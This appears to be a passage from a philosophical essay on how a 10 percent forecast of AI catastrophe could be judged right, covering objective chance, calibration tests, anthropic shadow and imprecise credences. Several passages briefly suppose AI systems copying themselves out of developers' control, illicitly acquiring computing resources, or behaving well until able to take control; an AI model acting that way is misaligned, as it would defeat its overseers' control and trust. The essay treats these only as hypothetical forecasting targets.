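On Lewis's account, the best theory depends on the future as well as the past, and some possible futures are so unusual that a different theory would be best if they happened. Today's chances may give such a future a small positive chance, but a person who is certain of today's chances has to rule it out. Lewis called this conflict with the Principal Principle the "Big Bad Bug", and Briggs (2008) examines it in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. The conflict matters little here, since a catastrophe on one planet would hardly change the best theory of the universe.

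Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, also bases chances on the pattern of actual events, but does not require them to follow from laws of nature. He compares them to the shade of a grey wall in a black-and-white photograph. Each grain is black or white, but if about 40 percent are white in every patch of reasonable size, the grey is a real feature of the photograph. In the same way, there is a real chance of drawing a spade from a well-shuffled pack, and of getting lung cancer after years of heavy smoking.

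Every chance of this kind belongs to a well-defined set-up, such as a decent flip of a fair coin. Hoefer allows chances for rare events, for instance where the structure of a gambling device largely explains its behaviour. AI catastrophe seems to have neither a suitable pattern of events nor a suitable structure behind it. If so, on this account it has no objective chance for a 10 percent credence to match. We could look for a pattern in a broader set-up, such as the introduction of a powerful new technology, but then we would face the reference class problem again.

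Another proposal, in *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, is that the chance of an event is the credence a perfect reasoner would have if they knew everything that anyone could know at the time. This makes it much easier to say that AI catastrophe has an objective chance. But that chance then depends on what a body of evidence supports, and people who disagree about AI cannot settle that.

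The accounts that most readily assign an objective chance to AI catastrophe therefore offer no practical way to find out what that chance is. Hoefer's account stays closest to observable frequencies, but it probably doesn't assign one.

### If the future is already settled

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the present state of the world settles whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Lewis thought that all chances would then be 0 or 1. A 10 percent credence would differ from the chance by 10 or 90 percentage points, and every uncertain forecast would fail, as it would under strict calibration.

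Nobody knows whether the laws of physics are deterministic. Quantum mechanics is usually understood to involve chance, but Hoefer points out that it has a deterministic version, Bohmian mechanics. It would be very odd if nobody could say whether a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe might be right until physicists settled this.

Hoefer argues that determinism is compatible with chances between 0 and 1. One objection is that a complete history of the world, together with deterministic laws, implies whether a coin will land heads, so a person who knew all this should have a credence of 1 or 0 in heads. If that information is admissible, the Principal Principle requires their credence to equal the chance, so the chance must also be 1 or 0. Hoefer replies that information that implies the outcome is inadmissible, like the witness's report. The principle then doesn't constrain this person's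 credence, and the chance of heads can still be 50 percent.

Barry Loewer reaches a similar conclusion by revising Lewis's account so that the best theory can include probabilities for the initial state of the universe, as theories of heat already do. Some deterministic systems also have stable probabilities that hardly depend on how they start. For example, the numbers on a roulette wheel come up about equally often even though people spin it with varying force. The development of AI may be more sensitive to how it starts. If small changes in the assumed starting probabilities would move the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 40 percent, determinism would still allow such a chance, but it would have no obvious value.

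### The chance as of when?

Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each junction to decide which way to go.

| Time | Situation | Chance of reaching the centre by noon |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Enters the labyrinth | 42% |
| 11:30 | Has strayed into a bad region | 26% |
| 11:45 | Is close to the centre | 78% |
| 11:49 onwards | Has reached the centre | 100% |

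Someone who said 42 percent at 11:00 was right, and so was someone who said 26 percent at 11:30. Lewis thinks people who mention no time usually mean the chance at the start of the period in question. Ord's 2020 estimate of about 10 percent within 100 years would then refer to the chance as of 2020. By 2121 the chance will be 0 or 1, because the outcome will be in the past and no longer a matter of chance, but that will not show that Ord was wrong.

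A later chance is the earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between, so today's chance is an average of the chances that may follow. If the chance of AI catastrophe is 10 percent now and rises to 42 percent because companies begin to race, a forecaster who gives each figure at the time is right both times.

The chance on a given date also reflects facts that nobody has discovered. Lewis counts every detail of the past and present as admissible, however hard to discover. If engineers have already built a dangerous flaw into an AI system, the flaw affects today's chance even though no forecaster could have accounted for it.

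Hoefer rejects the idea that chances change with time. He says that a fair coin tossed yesterday still has a 50 percent chance of having landed heads, and that someone who has not heard the result can reasonably bet on either side at even odds. On this view, a forecast must be based on a set-up instead of a date. This makes little difference for AI, because any plausible set-up would have to describe how far the technology and its regulation had developed.

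### Is chance the right aim?

Tang's example of Jack is also evidence against the view that a credence should aim to match the chance, since 60 percent is a sensible credence in each of Jack's assertions even though each has a chance of 0 or 1. The Principal Principle gives the same answer, because someone who is 60 percent confident that the chance is 1 and 40 percent confident that it is 0 should have a credence of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Following the principle without knowing the chance may therefore guarantee a credence that differs from the chance.

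Hájek's defenders can reply that failing to achieve an aim does not make a person unreasonable. A justified credence can differ from the chance, just as a justified belief can be false. This seems right, but it limits what we can infer from a match about whether a credence is justified. If the chance of AI catastrophe is 46 percent, someone who drew that number from a hat has achieved the aim, while a careful forecaster who said 10 percent has not.

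Tang also considers an all-knowing being who gives a credence of 100 percent to every truth and 0 percent to every falsehood. If AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance but will in fact happen, this being's credence in it is 100 percent, which misses the chance by 90 points. It would be absurd to call that a worse credence than 10 percent. One could reply that statements about a chancy future are not yet true or false, so even an all-knowing being would have no truth to know. Tang accepts that this reply is possible but notes that it relies on a controversial view of time and an untraditional view of God.

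A simpler reply is that chance is the best guide only for people without inadmissible evidence. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes Lewis's plain statement of the principle, which makes an exception for anyone with "reliable news from the future". The reply removes the absurdity, but it also suggests that we use chance as a substitute for truth when we cannot do better.

Cariani explains in *Chance, Credence and Circles* that Pettigrew considered measuring a credence by its distance from the chance, as Hájek's proposal suggests, but decided against it. Pettigrew regards chances as "information-losing summaries of the truths" and sees no reason why someone who cares only about accuracy should want to match a summary. He therefore measures accuracy against the truth and tries to show that people should still set their credences by the chances they know.

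Cariani illustrates the argument with a basketball player, Diana, who is about to take a shot. Steph is certain that her chance of scoring is 40 percent but has a credence of 90 percent that she will. Calculated with the chance, the expected Brier score of his credence is

0.4 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49

while a credence of 40 percent would have a better expected score, 0.24. Pettigrew's rule is roughly that a credence is irrational if some alternative has a better expected score according to every chance hypothesis that is still possible. Steph's credence breaks this rule.

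Cariani objects that the rule may assume too much of what it is supposed to prove. We ordinarily calculate expected scores with a person's own credences. If we use Steph's, his 90 percent has an expected score of 0.09 and 40 percent has a worse score of 0.34, so he has no reason to change. Only someone who already thinks that known chances should override other credences will prefer the calculation that uses the chance.

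That criticism of the argument is fair, although the argument's conclusion is hard to doubt. Pettigrew's view also accounts for the all-knowing being better than Hájek's does, because on Pettigrew's view that being's credences are perfectly accurate.

### Forecasts that change the risk

A forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probability gives the example of a person who bets heavily on sleeping well and then lies awake because of the bet. A warning about AI similarly changes the chance of catastrophe if people act on it.

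Suppose the chance of AI catastrophe is 10 percent if precautions stay as they are. A respected forecaster announces 10 percent, and governments respond with measures that halve the risk. The forecast was correct if the forecaster meant the chance under existing precautions, but too high if the forecaster meant the chance after governments responded.

| What the forecaster meant (invented example) | Correct figure |
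|---|---|
| The chance if precautions stay as they are | 10% |
| The chance just before the announcement, if governments were certain to respond | 5% |
| The chance just before the announcement, if there was a 60% chance that they would respond | 7% |
| The chance once governments have acted | 5% |

The forecast was correct as a warning about existing precautions but too high as an unconditional forecast, because the chance of catastrophe before the announcement already reflected the response to it.

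A forecaster could try to allow for the response too. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and the measures reduce it in proportion to the announced figure, so that announcing 5 percent reduces it by a quarter and announcing 10 percent halves it. An announcement of about 6.7 percent would then be accurate, because it would reduce the risk by a third, to 6.7 percent. But announcing 10 percent would reduce the risk to 5 percent, so a forecaster who cares about the outcome has a reason to exaggerate.

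Conditional forecasts remove this conflict. The forecaster can say that the chance is 10 percent with present precautions and 5 percent with the proposed measures, and both figures can be correct whatever governments decide. There may also be no such thing as an objective chance that a government will choose one policy over another. Hoefer, following Hájek, says that there is typically no objective chance that a person will decide to flip a coin, only a chance of heads if they do. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* similarly describes a shopper who wonders how likely oysters are to cause food poisoning in January, without supposing that there is a chance of it being January. If political choices have no objective chances, an unconditional forecast of AI catastrophe may have no objective chance to match, but a conditional forecast still could.

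Conditional forecasts need careful wording, however. Suppose governments will adopt the measures if, and only if, they see alarming signs from AI systems. With those signs, the chance of catastrophe would be 30 percent without the measures and 15 percent with them. Without the signs, the chance would be 5 percent. Catastrophe is then three times as likely given that governments adopt the measures as given that they do not, even though the measures halve the risk when the signs appear. To show what the measures would achieve, a forecaster has to compare the chances with and without them in the same circumstances.

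## What the outcome can show about the forecast

AI catastrophe will either happen or not, and the outcome will be one piece of evidence about a 10 percent credence in it, whether or not the catastrophe has an objective chance. We can use Bayes's rule to work out how strong that evidence is.

Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe 10 percent and another gives it 1 percent. You think one of them has the right figure but have no idea which, so your trust in each is 50 percent. Once you know the outcome, you should adjust your trust in proportion to the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. If there is no catastrophe, your trust in the first forecaster becomes

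(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476

or about 48 percent. If there is a catastrophe, the same calculation with 0.10 and 0.01 gives about 91 percent.

Before the outcome, your own credence in a catastrophe should be 5.5 percent, the average of the two figures. You should therefore be 94.5 percent confident that you will learn almost nothing from the outcome about which forecaster to trust. Your trust in the first forecaster would fall below 5 percent only after 31 independent non-events of this kind. If the forecasts cover 75 years at a constant yearly risk, ten years without a catastrophe lower that trust only from 50 to 49.7 percent.

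How much the outcome changes your trust in the 10 percent forecaster depends on the rival. The table shows your trust after each outcome, starting from 50 percent in every row.

| Rival's credence | Trust in the 10% forecaster if no catastrophe | Trust in the 10% forecaster if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 5% | 49% | 67% |
| 20% | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 9% |

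A century without an AI catastrophe would refute a forecast that catastrophe was almost certain, but it would hardly distinguish between forecasts of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, where much of the current disagreement lies.

### Testing a forecaster alone

These calculations compare two forecasters, but we might prefer a test that a single forecaster passes or fails. Foster and Vohra discuss what such a test can achieve in their survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), using two definitions. In both, ε is a small allowance for error, such as 5 percent.

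- A test *passes the truth* if a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the outcomes.
- A forecaster can *ignorantly pass* a test if some method, which may involve random choices, passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and passes anyone who forecasts the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass it too.

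Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, an expert announces it as their only forecast, and the examiner's test must pass the expert at least 95 percent of the time. The examiner cannot fail the expert when the catastrophe happens, because that would fail them 10 percent of the time. Failing them when it doesn't happen would fail them 90 percent of the time. Everyone who announces 10 percent must therefore pass whatever happens, including someone who picked the number at random. The examiner can fail only people who gave a probability of 5 percent or less to what happened, such as someone who forecast a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that then occurred.

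For longer tests, Sandroni's proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the process that produces the outcomes. A forecaster who knew Nature's plan could pass the test by calculating and announcing the true probabilities. A standard theorem about such games implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does just as well without knowing the plan. Foster and Vohra had proved a similar result for calibration in 1998. For example, a person who knows no meteorology can choose forecasts, partly at random, that are almost certain to become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

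Track records still have some value even though a forecaster could pass without knowledge, because few real forecasters follow a strategy designed to defeat the test. Such a strategy can also be very hard to carry out. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, and many encryption systems rely on the difficulty of that problem. Other researchers avoid Sandroni's result by letting the test run indefinitely or by limiting the processes that may generate the outcomes. None of these remedies helps with AI catastrophe, because they all need a long series of outcomes.

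### Dawid on the risk to one individual

Even an endless series of events would not be enough to determine the right probability for any one of them. Dawid, whose 1982 theorem concerned coherent forecasters, returned to this problem in *On Individual Risk* (2018), which considers two ways to connect an individual's risk with the frequencies in a group.

One way to estimate the probability of a single event is to look at how often similar events happen. For the risk that a student called Karl will fail a statistics exam, we could use the share of his other exams that he fails or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ, so this approach runs into the reference class problem.

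The other way is to start with a forecast for each individual and ask what the frequencies require of them all. Dawid calls a set of forecasts valid, relative to some body of information, if it meets two conditions:

- the forecasts use only that information;
- they match the frequencies in every subset of cases that an examiner could pick out using the same information.

Dawid showed that if two forecasters both make valid forecasts for an infinite series of cases, the differences between their forecasts must shrink towards 0, so the frequencies almost determine the individual probabilities. But a forecaster can change any finite number of forecasts without affecting their validity. Someone with valid forecasts on infinitely many questions could change their credence in AI catastrophe from 10 to 90 percent, and the set would still be valid.

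Dawid also does not think that imagining many repetitions of history solves the problem of the single case. He considers that idea closer to science fiction than to science, although he accepts that picturing "possible futures" can help people understand a probability they already have.

He regards an individual risk as a personal judgement that other people may have good reason to trust. To forecast whether a prisoner called Cain would be violent if released, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and similar people, then state the odds at which he would bet. Others could check how his forecasts for many prisoners had turned out. They should not ask how close his figures were to the prisoners' objective risks, because in his view "there are no such things!"

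*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a related limit for machine-learning systems that predict a quantity, such as a crime rate, by giving a probability for each range of values. No finite set of data can verify that such a system, if it has no random elements, is right about each individual case. For any check, there is another possible world in which the system is badly wrong about individual cases but is at least as likely to pass as it is in ours.

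### Settling a disagreement between two forecasters

Even if we cannot certify a single forecaster, we may be able to show that one of two forecasters is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a procedure for doing this when the two disagree often enough.

1. Find all the cases in which the two forecasts differ by more than some margin, such as 5 percentage points.
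2. Separate the cases in which the first forecaster gave the higher number from those in which the second did.
3. In each group, compare each forecaster's average forecast with the share of cases in which the event happened.
4. Choose the group and forecaster with the largest error, allowing for the size of the group, and shift all of that forecaster's numbers in the group by the amount of the error.
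5. Repeat until the two disagree in only a few cases.

Suppose two people forecast 1,000 possible accidents and disagree on 400 of them, where one says 10 percent and the other says 1 percent. If 16 of the 400 happen, the true share is 4 percent, so the first person's forecasts were 6 points too high and the second's were 3 points too low. Lowering the first person's 400 forecasts by 6 points reduces their average Brier score (lower is better) over all 1,000 questions by 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.00144. Every such correction lowers someone's score, and no score can fall below 0, so the corrections must eventually end.

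This result is strong because two people who accept the same data cannot reasonably keep disagreeing about a large share of cases. But it doesn't guarantee that what they agree on is true. Roth and colleagues point out that no record of rainfall could distinguish a world where the chance of rain is 50 percent every day from one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began.

The procedure also leaves some cases unsettled. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, a hypothetical man in the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They say they can tell Kasey nothing about his true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is feasible because there are few of them.

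AI catastrophe raises the same problem as Kasey's case. Two forecasters could reconcile their views on thousands of accidents, elections and epidemics, and still disagree about AI catastrophe, with one giving it 10 percent and the other 1 percent. A panel of experts might not resolve the disagreement, as the 2022 tournament showed. The procedure could still help indirectly, by showing which forecaster's probabilities tend to be too high on the most similar questions whose answers we can check.

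### When nobody is left to judge

So far we have assumed that somebody learns the outcome. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which perfectly calibrated forecasters give human extinction by AI a 10 percent chance. Humanity dies out in 100 worlds and survives in 900. If the survivors could pool their records, they would find 900 forecasts of 10 percent and no extinctions, and would conclude that the method greatly overestimated the risk.

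Suppose an AI catastrophe leaves no survivors in 100 of 1,000 worlds. People in the other 900 would wrongly prefer a credence of 1 percent to one of 10 percent, because 1 percent gets a better Brier score whenever there is no catastrophe. Over all 1,000 worlds, 10 percent is the better forecast, with an average score of 0.09 compared with 0.098 for 1 percent (lower is better). The survivors' scores leave out the 100 worlds in which 10 percent does better.

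Survivors should still take their survival into account. If we add another 1,000 worlds in which the risk is 1 percent, 990 of them survive. A survivor who cannot tell which kind of world they live in should then be 900/1,890, or 47.6 percent, confident that the risk was 10 percent, which is the same small shift as before. But it would be a mistake to pool the survivors' records and treat them as a fair sample of all the forecasts.

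If the catastrophe is extinction, no one will be alive to see the evidence that would have raised trust in the 10 percent forecaster to 91 percent. The final outcome can therefore only lower the more worried forecaster's reputation among anyone alive to judge it.

Some catastrophes would leave survivors who could observe the outcome. Suppose the 10 percent consists of 4 percent for extinction and 6 percent for permanent loss of control without extinction. Of 1,000 worlds, 960 would still contain people, and 60 of those would have suffered a catastrophe. People would therefore observe a catastrophe in 6.25 percent of the surviving worlds, which is below 10 percent but much closer to it than the zero they would observe if every catastrophe caused extinction. They might still struggle to recognise the catastrophe, because they could not be sure that the loss of control was permanent.

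### Does survival hide past risks?

The same concern arises when we estimate the risk of natural disasters from the past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented us from existing. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody would exist to look back on. The paper's examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars.

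In one of their examples, each period has a 50 percent chance of an enormous eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Each period therefore has a 5 percent chance of an eruption that humanity survives and a 50 percent chance of no eruption. Survivors should expect to find eruptions in 5/55, or one in 11, of past periods, but the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

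Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply the observed frequency by 5.5. The arithmetic uses a known chance of eruption to predict what survivors will probably see. Survivors don't know that chance and have to infer it from what they see, and their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

For example, if 11 periods included one eruption, which people survived, we can compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

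| Evidence | Which chance it favours | By what factor |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1/11 | About 281 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 1/2 | About 3.9 |
| Both together | 1/11 | About 72 |

Ćirković and his co-authors are right about the second row, but the evidence in the first row is stronger. The combined evidence favours a chance equal to the observed frequency, as it would for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

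Thomas supports this with the example of Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so human survival cannot bias her sample. She should estimate the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency. Jack, a human who knows the same history, has only the extra evidence that he is Jack and not Jill, which seems irrelevant to volcanoes.

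The idea of the shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. Thomas replies that the catch is uninformative because the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with the fish. If an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Our existence is like the expert's net, because whether we exist depends on how dangerous the past was.

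Thomas makes a similar objection to a study of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They worried that if humans needed a long time to become capable of studying their own past, any humans who studied it would find that their species had survived a long time. Thomas answers that long survival is still evidence of low risk. Surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction rate is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000.

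The argument is convincing for ordinary evidence about the past, but it assumes that people should match their credences to known chances even when the event affects how many people will exist. Thomas thinks they should. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise, and Thomas expects the assumption to be controversial.

The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes. Until recently no AI system could have caused a catastrophe, so a forecaster who put the risk at 1 percent and one who put it at 10 percent would both have expected us to survive this long. Our survival is therefore weak evidence for either forecast over the other, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

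### How much a credence should move

We can check whether a forecaster changes their mind sensibly before the outcome is known. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from the fact that rational people cannot expect their credence to rise or fall. If you expect to be at 15 percent next year, you should be at 15 percent now.

The test uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current credence. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is 0 once the answer is known, so the total movement a forecaster should expect is

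starting credence × (1 − starting credence)

which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a credence of 10 percent.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25 percent, so the expected movement should be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, and the movement is 0.3125 either way. The first toss is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the average movement is 0.1875, which matches the expected value.

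Now suppose a forecaster's credence in AI catastrophe goes from 10 percent to 30, 5, 20 and finally 0. The movement is

0.20² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.165

which is nearly twice the expected 0.09. It looks as though the forecaster overreacted to the news, but one path is very weak evidence of that. An average of 0.09 allows some paths to move much more, provided that others move less. By the bound that Augenblick and Rabin prove, we can reject a single path that starts at 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent level, only if its movement exceeds 1.64. A forecaster would have to swing by 20 points more than 40 times. The authors think the real threshold is lower, but 0.165 is only a tenth of the one they prove.

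A single path can never fail for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. Each safe day slightly raises an observer's confidence in a win, and if no gaffe comes, the total movement is tiny. A credence in AI catastrophe could behave the same way. If it fell from 10 percent to 0 in 100 equal steps as safe years passed, the movement would be only 0.0001. That could be rational, because a catastrophe in any of those years would have caused a large jump.

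The missing observer affects this test too. If no news arrives before the outcome, a credence of 10 percent jumps either to 0, a movement (squared change) of 0.01, or to 100 percent, a movement of 0.81. The expected movement is 0.09, but nobody can record the larger figure after an extinction.

The test is more powerful with many independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait. In large sports betting markets, Augenblick and Rabin found about the right amount of movement after removing very rapid price changes. We can't get the same power by collecting many people's credences in AI catastrophe, because they all respond to the same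 news. But we could measure how much a forecaster's credences move on other questions and discount their swings on AI accordingly.

Forecasters can also use the figure of 0.09 to check whether their credence is moving too much. Each of Carlsmith's mood-driven swings between about 1 and 10 percent adds 0.0081 to the sum of squared changes, so 11 of them would add up to nearly the whole 0.09 that a person at 10 percent should expect before the question is settled.

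### Warning events and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can make earlier evidence more useful by saying in advance how they would respond to it. Suppose the 10 percent forecaster names a warning event, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control and causes serious damage before 2031. They give it a 40 percent chance, and say that their credence in AI catastrophe will be 22 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. These figures are consistent, because

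0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.10

Suppose the forecaster at 1 percent gives the same event a 10 percent chance. If you trust both forecasters equally at first, your trust in the first will rise to 80 percent if the warning comes and fall to 40 percent if it does not. You would learn more even from the absence of a warning than from a century without a catastrophe, which would lower your trust only to 48 percent.

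An early warning event can help show which forecasters to believe about catastrophe only if they disagree about how likely that event is. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a deadly or very costly AI-driven event would be a poor test, because experts and superforecasters give it similar chances. Such an event might still be an important warning for governments.

If the warning event happens, it supports the forecaster's 40 percent forecast of that event, but it does not test the claim that catastrophe then has a 22 percent chance. A forecaster might be good at predicting accidents and still be wrong about whether accidents lead to human extinction. To test the second claim, we would need further events between the warning and the catastrophe, each with its own conditional forecast, and the last forecast could be tested only by whether the catastrophe happened.

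Conditional forecasts make it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence. A person who would become more worried after a warning must become less worried if none arrives. If 2031 passes without a warning and the forecaster is still at 10 percent instead of 2, they should be able to point to other bad news. Some people who expect dangerous AI to behave well until it can take control may think a period without warnings is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming. They can reasonably stay at 10 percent after such a period, but then they cannot treat a warning as support for their view either.

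## Ranges instead of single numbers, and decisions taken only once

Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises gave estimates from about 1 to 40 percent. A forecaster who takes that range seriously may still report 10 percent, but their evidence may support only the range.

The philosopher Scott Sturgeon gives a case in which a range seems right. A box holds many well-mixed balls, and all we know is that 80 to 90 percent of them are red. Sturgeon thinks our credence in drawing a red ball should be the range from 80 to 90 percent rather than any single number within it. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. Other philosophers reply that we should have a single credence even here, and that at most we are unsure which one.

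Now suppose we know only that between 1 and 40 percent of the balls are red. To reach a single credence, we have to decide how likely each percentage is. If we assume that every percentage from 1 to 40 is equally likely, our credence in red should be 20.5 percent. If we assume instead that every doubling is equally likely, so that the share is as likely to be between 1 and 2 percent as between 10 and 20, our credence should be 10.6 percent. We know nothing about the box that favours either assumption.

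### Why the data might never settle the number

According to a 2026 argument, evidence about AI will leave us in this position for a long time. In this argument, a probability is "canonical" if every reasonable scientific approach gives roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because each new observation of an asteroid's path narrows the estimate for all astronomers. Rival theories of advanced AI fit the evidence so far about equally well, so the probability of AI catastrophe is non-canonical.

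Such evidence does not change the odds between the theories. The starting odds depend on which theories a person finds simple, and that varies with their general outlook. Someone who thinks mainly about machines pursuing the wrong goals finds disaster simpler to describe than safety, while someone who thinks mainly about institutions adapting to new technology may find the opposite.

Suppose high-risk theories imply a 46 percent chance of AI catastrophe and low-risk theories imply 1 percent. One person favours the high-risk theories by 256 to 1, and another favours the low-risk theories by the same factor. Their credences in catastrophe are 45.8 and 1.2 percent. Evidence that doubled the odds of the high-risk theories would raise the second person's credence only to 1.3 percent.

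New evidence may not bring the two people closer together. If an AI system discovers thousands of security flaws in common software, one of them may see a dangerous ability and the other a useful tool for defence. Their odds start 16 doublings apart. If each piece of evidence changes the gap by one doubling, and 40 percent of the evidence widens it, they will need 80 pieces on average to agree, or 800 if 49 percent widens it.

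The argument also applies to the definition of the event. No simulation runs long enough to show that a loss of control is permanent, so people have to choose a rule for which cases count. People who choose different rules will calculate the probabilities of slightly different events.

The objection that a patient reasoner could find evidence to distinguish the theories applies here too. Defenders answer that a theory of AI has many parts, so its supporters can adjust one to fit a new finding and leave the forecast of catastrophe unchanged. But a theory that fits a finding only after being adjusted did not predict it, and a rival theory that did should gain credence.

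The argument's remedy also suggests that the problem could be temporary. People with opposing views could agree in advance on a warning event, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on how they would all respond to it. The argument explains well why credences in AI catastrophe vary so widely now, but it does not prove that they always will. It also does not show that they are all equally reasonable, since one of the outlooks may be better.

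A range can also be too narrow, because nobody has thought of every way that AI could cause a disaster. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this a deeper problem than not knowing the probabilities of events we can list. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The United States government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

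The process would add disasters that nobody had considered. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to reduce some fears too, because underwriters would give implausible stories a low probability. It seems a sensible way to improve the list of disasters, but underwriters would face the same disagreements about advanced AI as everyone else, so their probabilities might be no more canonical than existing ones.

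### Can a range be reliable?

If the evidence supports only a range, we need to know what would make the range reliable. Tang, whose account of justified credence starts from its ground, finds in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* that the main reliabilist accounts don't apply well to ranges.

Suppose we know only that between 1 and 40 percent of the balls in the second box are red, and the actual share is exactly 10 percent. The objective probability of drawing red is then 10 percent, which a range cannot match. The truth-ratio among many such draws is also a single number. Requiring only that the truth-ratio fall somewhere inside the range would make reliability too easy, because a person who gave every proposition a credence of 0 to 100 percent would always pass.

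Scoring ranges for accuracy doesn't work well either. One proposal applies the Brier score, where lower is better, to whichever end of the range is closer to the truth. A credence of 1 to 40 percent in AI catastrophe then scores 0.36 if the catastrophe happens and 0.0001 if it does not. A credence of 10 percent scores 0.81 or 0.01, so the range scores better in both cases. A range from 0 to 100 percent always gets a perfect score of 0.

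Tang shows that adding a penalty for width creates another problem. A range of 10 to 90 percent scores 0.01 plus the penalty whatever happens, and a single credence of 50 percent always scores 0.25. So the range always does better if the penalty is below 0.24 and always does worse if it is above 0.24. Either way, a person's evidence makes no difference to which one scores better. Miriam Schoenfield has proved more generally that, on any numerical measure of accuracy that meets some plausible conditions, for every range there is a single credence that is at least as accurate however things turn out.

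Tang's solution is to interpret the range differently. When a person has a credence of 1 to 40 percent, there may be no fact about whether their credence is 1 percent, 40 percent or something in between, and no definite attitude that corresponds to the whole range. Tang calls this an indeterminate credence and thinks it can be justified if the objective probability, given the person's ground, is indeterminate over the same range.

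For the second box, the relevant reference class is draws by people who know only that 1 to 40 percent of the balls are red. They can't tell from that range whether the boxes in this class have 1, 10 or 40 percent red balls, so they can't tell how often the draws are red.

The reference class depends on our evidence and not on what is actually in the box. In an example from Tang, we know that either 20 or 85 percent of the balls are red, and have no reason to favour either. A witness who is right 99 percent of the time then says it is 20 percent. Our credence in drawing red should now be about 20.7 percent, even if the witness is wrong this time. The class therefore should not be limited to boxes with the same share of red balls as the actual one.

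The witness's record provides weights for the two possibilities, which gives a single number. The same distinction applies to AI. If a forecaster's evidence supports a 20 percent credence that alignment is hard, the earlier figures give a 10 percent credence in catastrophe. If the evidence shows only that alignment is either hard or easy, the credence in catastrophe should be indeterminate between 1 and 46 percent.

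This account of ranges is better than the others, but it may apply too widely. Nearly every forecast faces the reference class problem, so if an unsettled reference class makes a credence indeterminate, very few credences outside games of chance will have a definite value.

### The same number can be more or less stable

A 10 percent credence that a fair ten-sided die will land on one is very stable, because past rolls don't affect it as long as we are sure the die is fair. A 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe can change a lot. Suppose the forecaster who thinks alignment is 20 percent likely to be hard reads about an experimental result that is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Their credence in catastrophe should rise from 10 to about 20 percent. A result three times as likely if alignment is easy should instead lower it to about 4.5 percent.

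The expected movement (the sum of squared changes) is 0.09 in both cases, as it is for any credence that starts at 10 percent. With the die, all the movement comes when it lands, while with AI much of it may come earlier. This difference in stability gives the AI forecaster more to gain from research and more reason to check whether an old estimate is still good. It isn't a reason to think either credence is too high or low, or for the two people to accept different odds on a bet today.

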